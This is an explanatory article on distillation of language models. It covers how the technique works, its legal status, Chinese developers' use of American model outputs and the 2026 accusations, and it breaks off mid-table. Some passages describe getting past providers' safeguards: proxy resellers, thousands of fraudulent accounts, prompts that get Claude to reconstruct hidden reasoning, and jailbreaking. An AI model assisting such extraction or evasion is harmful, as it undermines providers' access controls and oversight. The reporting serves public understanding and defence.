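# OpenAI and Anthropic's measures against distillation and the delay of Chinese AI models

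## What distillation is and why a developer would train on a rival's model

On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese AI developers by making distillation harder. Distillation here means training new models on the answers of American ones. One anonymous source said the safeguards had "partly" delayed GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

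OpenAI, an American company, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Its American competitor Anthropic makes the Claude models. In China, Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and its rival Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Training adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that make up a model, until the student's outputs resemble the teacher's. It does not copy the teacher's parameters to the student.

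### The original method

The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The three Google researchers could get accurate predictions from a large network, or by averaging the predictions of several networks, but both methods were too slow and expensive to offer to many users. They wanted a small network that kept most of the accuracy.

A network that sorts pictures gives a probability to every category, including the wrong ones. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance that it is a carrot. A student model trained on the full list of probabilities learns which things the teacher model treats as similar, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

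Language models do the same with tokens, the words and pieces of words from which they build text. At each position the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities: a teacher that gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1 gives them about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2. In Hinton's method both models run at the same raised temperature, and the student trains to reduce a loss, a number that measures its error against the teacher's probabilities $p_i$:

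$$L_{\text{soft}} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature gives more weight to differences among very small probabilities, which are often informative but would otherwise barely affect the sum. When Hinton and colleagues also had the correct labels, they added the ordinary loss on those labels, with a lower weight. The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in proportion when the temperature changes.

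They tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The same smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set, after they corrected its bias against the missing digit by an amount tuned on that same test set. Its only information about 3s came from the probability of "3" that the large network had assigned to other digits.

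### What an outsider can learn from text

A company that distils its own model can read all of the teacher's token probabilities. A customer who pays to use someone else's model usually receives only text, which shows the token chosen at each position but not the probabilities of that token or its alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that outside distillers have only the teacher's outputs to work with. Sokhansanj (2026) likewise found no evidence that they obtain token probabilities in the legal analysis *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*.

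The outsider therefore uses the ordinary loss of language-model training, with the teacher's reply in the place of text by a human author:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's reply, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The penalty at each position is larger when the student gives $y_t$ a lower probability.

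To see the difference, suppose a sentence begins "Take the tablets with" and only three tokens can follow. The last two columns show the direction and relative size of the push that one training step at temperature 1 gives the student's score for each token.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push if the teacher wrote "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
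| water | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The usual measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.085$$

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. Hinton's loss here is 0.887 nats, the sum of the 0.085 divergence and 0.802 for the teacher's own uncertainty. Training the student cannot remove the teacher's uncertainty.

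An outsider who sees only the word "food" computes a loss of $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69 nats, which does not reflect the teacher's 0.2 for "water". Training on that loss alone raises the student's probability for "food", and would keep raising it past 0.7 towards 1. If the teacher had written "milk", the loss would have been 1.61 and training would have lowered the probability for "food".

If the teacher picks its tokens in proportion to its probabilities, the average loss on sampled text over many replies is again 0.887 nats, and the average push equals the one from the full list. Sampled text can therefore teach the student the same thing, but noisily, so an outsider needs more of it. This is one reason a distiller wants a very large number of exchanges, each consisting of a request and the model's reply.

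### Where a rival's outputs enter training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens. A rival's outputs can supply only a small share of those tokens. Ten million replies of 2,000 tokens each would total 20 billion tokens, or 2% of one trillion.

They matter much more in post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Human experts can write these examples, but the work is slow and costs money. A distiller instead sends prompts to a rival's model, collects the replies and trains its own model on the pairs, using the text loss described above. The replies may include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model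 produces before its final answer.

In reinforcement learning, another part of post-training, the student attempts tasks and training rewards good results. This requires many tasks and a way to score the attempts, and a rival's model can provide both. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), distillers have used Claude to generate tens of thousands of separate tasks. Anthropic also said that accounts it traced to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and used the grades as rewards. A student trained on such rewards does not need any of Claude's text in its training data.

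A grade carries far less information than a page of text, but it applies to the student's own attempts, including mistakes that the teacher would never make and so never demonstrate. A distiller can get more information by also asking the teacher to explain a grade, or by submitting the student's reasoning for correction. The Frontier Model Forum lists both methods and describes an indirect one, in which a developer trains a third model to distinguish the teacher's replies from the student's, then trains the student until the third model can no longer do so.

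Grading is also useful before fine-tuning. A developer with a million examples of mixed quality, from any source, can have a stronger model score them, then train on only the best. The teacher influences the student by helping determine which examples it learns from.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than final answers

Suppose a prompt asks how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. A reasoning trace would show the steps, which are to factor 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent and multiply 4 × 3 × 2. A student model trained only on the answer has one or two tokens to learn from, and it can reduce its loss by associating 360 with 24. Training on the trace gives it a loss at every step, and the same steps work for other numbers, such as 720.

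A developer can still use a bare answer as an answer key, letting the student attempt the problem many times and rewarding the attempts that end in 24. But the student then has to find a working method by chance. On a hard problem, a weak model may fail a thousand times in a row, which uses computing power and produces no success to reward. Training on a stronger model's traces first gives the student a method to start from. The same applies to work with tools, where the student learns more from the record of commands, errors and corrections than from the finished program.

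The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for distillers. Its brief contains no experiment comparing them with final answers, so the argument here that traces are more valuable is based on how training works. The size of the advantage will vary with the task and the student model.

Because reasoning traces are useful for training, providers commonly show users a summary instead of the full text. Distillers have looked for ways around this. Anthropic described prompts from DeepSeek's accounts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstructed reasoning may differ from the trace that led to the answer, but it can still be a good worked example.

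### What distillation saves

The developer of a leading model pays for failed experiments, expert-written examples and long runs of reinforcement learning. A developer that trains on the model's outputs gets some of the results without repeating that work. Anthropic says this lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but it gives no figure. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, put the cost at 5 to 10 per cent of American spending in an interview for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), but he offered no calculation to support his estimate.

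The saving is especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. A former engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Once the American model has answered a difficult question, the Chinese team keeps the answer and can train on it as often as it likes, in one model after another.

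According to the same report, however, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The developer must still pay to pre-train the student, and the teacher's replies cover only the subjects it was asked about. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. A shortage of chips and a shortage of outputs from American models can therefore delay the same model at the same time, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the delay each caused.

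### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Distillation is a standard technique, and much of it is done within a single company. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company that distils its own model needs no outside permission and can use the teacher model's probabilities and internal workings as well as its text.

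Other developers distil under a licence. The owner of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may allow others to train on its outputs. Those developers can run the model on their own machines, so they too can read its full probabilities. The provider of a closed model can also grant permission by contract.

Unauthorised distillation breaks the teacher's terms of use or its access rules. Anthropic calls it "illicit" distillation, the Frontier Model Forum prefers "adversarial", and American agencies speak of distillation on an "industrial scale". The training may be technically identical to a licensed developer's. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI, an OpenAI competitor, had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. Musk also testified that AI companies generally do this to one another.

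Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers own the outputs but may not use the service to train competing AI models unless Anthropic expressly approves. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement likewise assigns the output to the customer and forbids using it to develop competing models, with two exceptions. Customers may build models that classify or organise data, provided they do not distribute those models, and they may customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service.

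On its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic says customers may use Claude's outputs to train tools for tasks such as summarising text or judging the sentiment of a review, but not to train general-purpose chatbots. Its reasons are that a model trained on Claude's outputs lacks Claude's safety measures, and that a customer who builds a rival product this way is using Anthropic's investment against it.

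Both companies separately restrict who can use their models. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and OpenAI's agreement bars use outside the countries it supports. A Chinese developer breaks Anthropic's access rules if it reaches Claude through a proxy service (a reseller that passes on requests through accounts it controls), regardless of what it does with the replies.

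### What the law leaves open

Distillation itself is legal, but a company may not be able to enforce a contractual ban on it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), the law scholars Henderson and Lemley observed that AI companies had suspended accounts for breaching their terms, but that none had yet gone to court for damages or an injunction. They thought there was a good reason for this. Copyright protects human authorship, so it largely doesn't cover a model's outputs, and a company that owns no right in the text may have nothing to license. In the United States, federal copyright law can also override state-law claims, such as breach of contract, that would create much the same control over copying. Henderson and Lemley expected bans on competition to fare worse in court than bans on harmful use.

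They also saw merit in that result, since enforceable bans would restrict competition and discourage honest research. But they acknowledged that it would leave developers with fewer means of preventing misuse.

The contracts differ in what a breach could cost. Anthropic's commercial terms limit each side's liability, as far as the law permits, to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for the duty to cover certain third-party claims. OpenAI's agreement sets a similar twelve-month limit but lifts it in some cases, including wilful misconduct. It also lets OpenAI claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, from a customer who breaks the restrictions on use, while Anthropic's terms exclude such losses. Either company would first have to prove its case. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that when a distiller spreads its requests over many accounts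 and proxies, the provider must show who acted, with what intent and with what measurable harm.

Companies could argue that distillation violates trade-secret law because a distiller with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more about a model than any ordinary customer. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak. An American appeals court once let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website, but that claim concerned a private database, and the plaintiff also alleged copying of software code. A model's replies are available to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj accepts that hidden reasoning traces would be a different matter but says there is no evidence that distillers have obtained them in full. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, but not of succeeding.

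He sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, and an ordinary breach of terms generally does not violate it. A distiller that returns under a false identity after the provider cuts it off is in a weaker legal position, because it is evading a barrier to access. On this view, the legal risk comes from how the distiller gained access, and the training itself may not be an offence.

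In July 2026 American officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases be intellectual property theft, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Members of Congress have proposed laws that would settle part of the question. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, an April 2026 bill, targets the extraction of technical features from closed American models. It would authorise sanctions on those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it that month. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), also a bill, treats such extraction as a threat to the United States. In October two House members proposed a milder measure,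 under which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reported that the agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

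## Chinese use of American model outputs and the first restrictions, 2023 to 2025

American researchers were among the first to train language models on OpenAI's answers, and did so openly. In March 2023 a team at Stanford University released Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers produced with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Anyone could download the set, so a developer in China could train on an American model's answers without opening an OpenAI account. Chinese teams also collected answers themselves, and many published their methods.

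### The Reuters document review

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. On 17 November 2026 it published its conclusion that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China, according to AsiaOne. Researchers used American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies then developed software to automate the process, and specialist staff prepared material for training smaller Chinese models.

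The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not instruct companies to use American models. One Chinese legal scholar proposed that Beijing go further and let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners objected. Cheung (2026) describes the proposal in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a review of dozens of papers for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute.

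Reuters collected documents and did not survey companies, so its findings show that the practice exists in many places, but not what share of Chinese developers train on American outputs or how much of any model's training data those outputs supply. Researchers may also leave such training out of what they publish, because a company has little reason to disclose that it broke a supplier's terms to build its flagship model.

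Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish papers one to two years after the experiments, so most of the papers he read concern the American models of 2023 and 2024. In one from 2024, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers to each question from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and corrected the weak ones by hand before training a model on them. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained models on outputs from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

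### Shanghai's experiments with o1

Some teams published much faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, as a preview and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ten weeks later Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in *O1 Replication Journey* that they had distilled o1. Six of the ten researchers were at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-72B, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter mathematics model. They chose Olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the existing solutions at greater length. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on the rewritten solutions, then on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1.

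The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The preview version of o1 solved 12, but a one-problem lead could easily be chance. o1-mini solved 21. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, points out that o1-mini was the teacher, so the student did not beat its teacher. The comparison includes no score for the Qwen model before this training, so the gain from the training is unknown.

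Reuters described a second experiment from the same paper. The team selected about 5,000 of the o1 solutions in which the model reconsidered its own steps, and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese. It then fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 examples in the two languages. This time the team did test the model before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
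| Planning questions, first set of 50 (experts' marks out of 100) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions, second set of 50 (experts' marks out of 100) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false premises in Chinese questions (%) | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| General factual questions in Chinese (%) | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| WildSafety, one of three safety tests (%) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

Although the training examples were all about mathematics, the model got better at planning. It became less accurate on facts, largely because its longer reasoning included made-up web searches and results.

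Huang and colleagues treated their success as a warning. They believed that undisclosed distillation was widespread among developers trying to match o1, and they rated seven such projects for openness on a 100-point scale. A preview of DeepSeek's reasoning model got 20 and Moonshot's k0-math got 16, compared with 79 for their own work. A low score shows that a developer disclosed little, which is consistent with distillation but does not prove it.

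The researchers argued that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher. They also argued that teams that rely on distillation invest less in computing infrastructure and in their own methods for search and reasoning, and so have to keep distilling. They still considered distillation useful, provided that developers also did the harder research.

### Distillation at Alibaba and Meituan

*DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic process built at Alibaba's cloud division. The team started with public and in-house collections of questions and answers, including a cleaned-up version of Alpaca. Stronger models then wrote new questions and answers, reworded old ones, checked facts and selected the examples most useful for training a small model. The team used Alibaba's Qwen-max for Chinese text and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o for other languages.

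The student models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned them on this text, then trained them on the token probabilities of larger Qwen models. The team kept only the ten most likely tokens at each position, whose probabilities added up to almost 1.

The team measured the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. Higher scores are better.

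| Student's parameters | Original score | After training on text | After training on probabilities too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.46 | 4.72 | 4.89 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.69 | 13.30 | 13.69 |
| 3 billion | 17.98 | 20.81 | 20.91 |
| 7 billion | 31.43 | 34.78 | 34.86 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the text. The largest student gained 3.35 points from it and another 0.08 from the probabilities. The team did not test OpenAI's contribution separately from Qwen-max's, so it is not possible to tell from the scores how much GPT-4 and GPT-4o added. But AlpacaEval's questions are in English, which suggests that the two OpenAI models added a good deal.

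This took little computing power. The team trained all the students on one server with eight A800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American export rules. It then released the models and the processed examples for anyone to download.

The same paper shows that industrial distillation in China need not involve an American teacher model. Alibaba distilled its own 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter one for a tool that completes database queries. Response time fell from 384 to 148 milliseconds, while the share of suggestions that users accepted fell only from 26.5 to 25.5 per cent.

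Reuters also described a February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan. The description matches *AgentConductor* by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026). The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan how several AI agents should share the work on a programming problem by choosing which agents take part, in what order, and which of them see one another's results. They fine-tuned the model on 4,500 examples built from sample plans written by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning to reward valid plans and code that passed its tests.

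The finished system solved 58.8 per cent of the programming problems in the APPS set at the first attempt, compared with 51.3 per cent for the next best system in the comparison. When the researchers left out the fine-tuning on GPT-4o's plans, 15 per cent of the student's plans were valid. When they left out only reinforcement learning, 56.5 per cent were valid and the system solved 29.8 per cent of the problems.

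The student model needed a few thousand GPT-4o outputs to get started, and its own practice then roughly doubled its score. Because it does more than imitate, the ceiling that Huang and colleagues described does not necessarily apply to it.

### The dispute over DeepSeek R1

These papers concern small or experimental models. The first major public dispute over a leading Chinese model began after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Within ten days, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek.

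Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The API is the interface that developers' software uses to send requests to a model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Wildeford and Bearman recall in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

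DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in a technical paper in January 2025 and in a longer, peer-reviewed version that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company started from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In one experiment, it applied reinforcement learning directly, rewarding correct answers without giving the model worked solutions to imitate. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand long reasoning examples, then used reinforcement learning, and later fine-tuned it again on a larger and more varied set of examples.

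R1-Zero is evidence that a developer can train a model to reason at length without copying o1's reasoning. But the method needs a capable base model, whose training data could have included OpenAI's outputs. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. DeepSeek added that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which the base model might have acquired knowledge. It also told the reviewers of its September paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

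This makes a model's statements about who made it, a popular kind of evidence, hard to interpret. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts that bypass a model's usual description of itself to test whether Chinese models would name a foreign developer. DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude, according to Cheung. He treats the test as evidence of distillation, but a model could give the same answer if its developer deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's replies or if its training data included enough of them from the web.

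Peer review of DeepSeek's paper resolved fewer questions than some of the coverage implied. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", meaning that others could verify and improve its algorithms, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The reviewers' comments also led DeepSeek to clarify the kinds of data it had used, Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But a critic who had read the 83-page supplement complained in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text had only one sentence about the training data.

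DeepSeek never released its training data. OpenAI and Microsoft published no account records, prompts or request counts to support the accusation in January 2025. DeepSeek's statements establish that its base model was trained on some OpenAI output. Outsiders could not check whether the company had also deliberately collected such output, or how much R1 gained from it. American companies did not publish more detailed accusations until February 2026.

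R1 also gave developers a new source of reasoning traces, because it shows them in full and its licence allows anyone to train on its outputs. A Chinese team that wanted long worked solutions no longer had to get them from an American model, although it might still prefer to train on a stronger model's outputs.

### The first restrictions

OpenAI had never offered its services in China, but many developers there used its API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries and regions it did not support. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China either.

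Blocking by location stops developers from connecting directly from China, but they can still buy access from resellers abroad. Wildeford and Bearman describe proxy services that resell access on a large scale. Microsoft also continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through its Azure cloud service.

The Shanghai experiments began two months after OpenAI's block took effect, and the team still obtained tens of thousands of solutions from o1. The team did not explain in its paper how it accessed the model. One of the researchers was at New York University, so the team may not have needed to evade the block.

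OpenAI's next restriction came with o1 in September 2024. The company showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full trace. Its stated reasons included user experience, monitoring the unedited reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and competitive advantage.

Distillers lost direct access to the best training material, but they could still collect final answers and the summaries. The Shanghai team also prompted o1-mini to expand its summary into a long solution, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning*. The student model that solved 13 examination problems had trained on solutions of this kind.

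In April 2025 OpenAI began verifying the organisations behind API accounts. To use some of its most advanced models, a developer had to submit a government-issued ID from a country OpenAI supported, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the requirement because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

Verification made it harder to open many accounts with access to the newest models, but older models remained available without it. The check identified a person connected with the account, who was not necessarily the one sending the requests. A reseller could pass it once and then serve customers OpenAI had not identified.

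Until September 2025, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in a country where Anthropic did business. On 5 September, Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operated. The ban included any company more than half owned by firms based in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own models, including through distillation.

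The new rule depended on who owned the customer, so Anthropic had to identify the owners. A proxy service with no Chinese owner could still buy access in its own name and pass on requests from China. None of these restrictions affected outputs that developers had already collected, such as the GPT-4 and GPT-4o examples in the dataset that Alibaba's researchers had publicly released.

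## The collection campaigns reported in 2026 and the companies' replies

### The February disclosures

On 12 February 2026, a year after the dispute over R1, OpenAI repeated its charge against DeepSeek in a memo to the U.S. House Select Committee on China. OpenAI said DeepSeek was distilling American models to "free-ride" on their capabilities and disguising its access to get past OpenAI's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security quotes a passage in which OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models. Caixin Global reported that OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity to China and a little to Russia.

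In the same memo, OpenAI warned Congress about how fast China was adding electricity supply and said that ChatGPT was growing by about 10 per cent a month, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. At about the same time, Google complained that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests in an attempt to clone it.

Anthropic published much larger numbers on 23 February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share was about 1 per cent of the total, but still many times the several thousand reasoning examples it had used to start R1's training.

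All three companies concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as writing code, using software tools and completing multi-step tasks. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude for politically safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies told it they had seen the same users. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior employees at the company. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the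 company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic also used the disclosure to defend American export controls on advanced chips. Critics of the controls cite fast Chinese progress as a sign that they do not work. Anthropic replied that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Its figures do not show this, because they measure how much the three companies queried Claude, and Anthropic published no measurement of how much the companies' models improved.

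### The White House memo

In a 23 April memo to the heads of federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused mostly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. In a passage quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and used jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions, to expose proprietary information.

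Kratsios said the government would share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies and help them develop defences. Lawfare dismissed this as "governmental fist-shaking" that was unlikely to worry Chinese developers. Kratsios, however, wrote that as detection improved, developers who built on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the reliability of their models. Seven months later, Reuters reported that such defences had slowed Chinese developers.

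Caixin Global reports that the White House issued a presidential memorandum on 5 June that requires agencies to partner with private companies against distillation. It also reports that Anthropic told the Senate in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July. It immediately ranked first in a public ranking of models that write code for web pages. Kratsios then accused Moonshot of drawing on Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, while developing K3. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

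Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that if Kratsios was right, Moonshot had researched, distilled, trained and released a leading model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness World Record.

The dates make it very unlikely that K3 was built mostly from Fable's outputs, since no company could pre-train a model of that size in two weeks. But Xia's reply does not rule out a smaller role, because a developer can pre-train a model over several months and fine-tune it on a rival's outputs just before release. Xia also counted from the day Fable returned to general use, but Anthropic had first launched it on 9 June and withdrawn it three days later on government orders.

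Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, gave a technical answer on 21 July. He was responding to talk that K3 was a "small distilled model". He said K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, the design of the network itself, and that Moonshot had not copied an existing model through distillation. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, an article for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, lists the main changes:

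- A new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as Moonshot would otherwise get out of 40 trillion. Huang said this halves the cost of reaching a given performance.
- A cheaper form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, lets the cost of training rise only in proportion to the length of the text. In the standard form, the cost of attention rises with the square of the length.
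- A different way of passing information between the network's layers keeps the training of so large a model stable and makes the finished model 25 per cent more efficient to run.

Moonshot also said that K3's design made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning additional resources into better performance.

These improvements mostly concern pre-training and the cost of running the model, so Moonshot could have made all of them and still fine-tuned K3 on Claude's answers. Huang denied that K3 was a copy, but that doesn't rule out Moonshot having used outputs from American models.

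Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, conceded that distillation could not account for the performance of Moonshot's K3, though he attacked the model because he thinks open-weight models reduce the commercial return on leading models, 李 reported. Outside researchers objected that the U.S. government had produced no evidence for its charge, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). China rejected the charge and insisted that its AI industry had advanced independently, as The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports.

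American companies were divided. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, published a joint letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. According to Caixin Global, they asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with unlawful extraction through specific legal and commercial rules. On 10 August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and stressed that it had used distillation throughout training.

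### The joint advisory of 8 September

On 8 September, a broader accusation came in joint advisory AA26-251A from three American security agencies: the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The accusation covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

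The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Awareness is a weaker charge than ordering or organising the campaigns. The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

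They were specific about which American models each company had used, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes. Caixin Global summarises some of the charges:

| Company | American models | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 |
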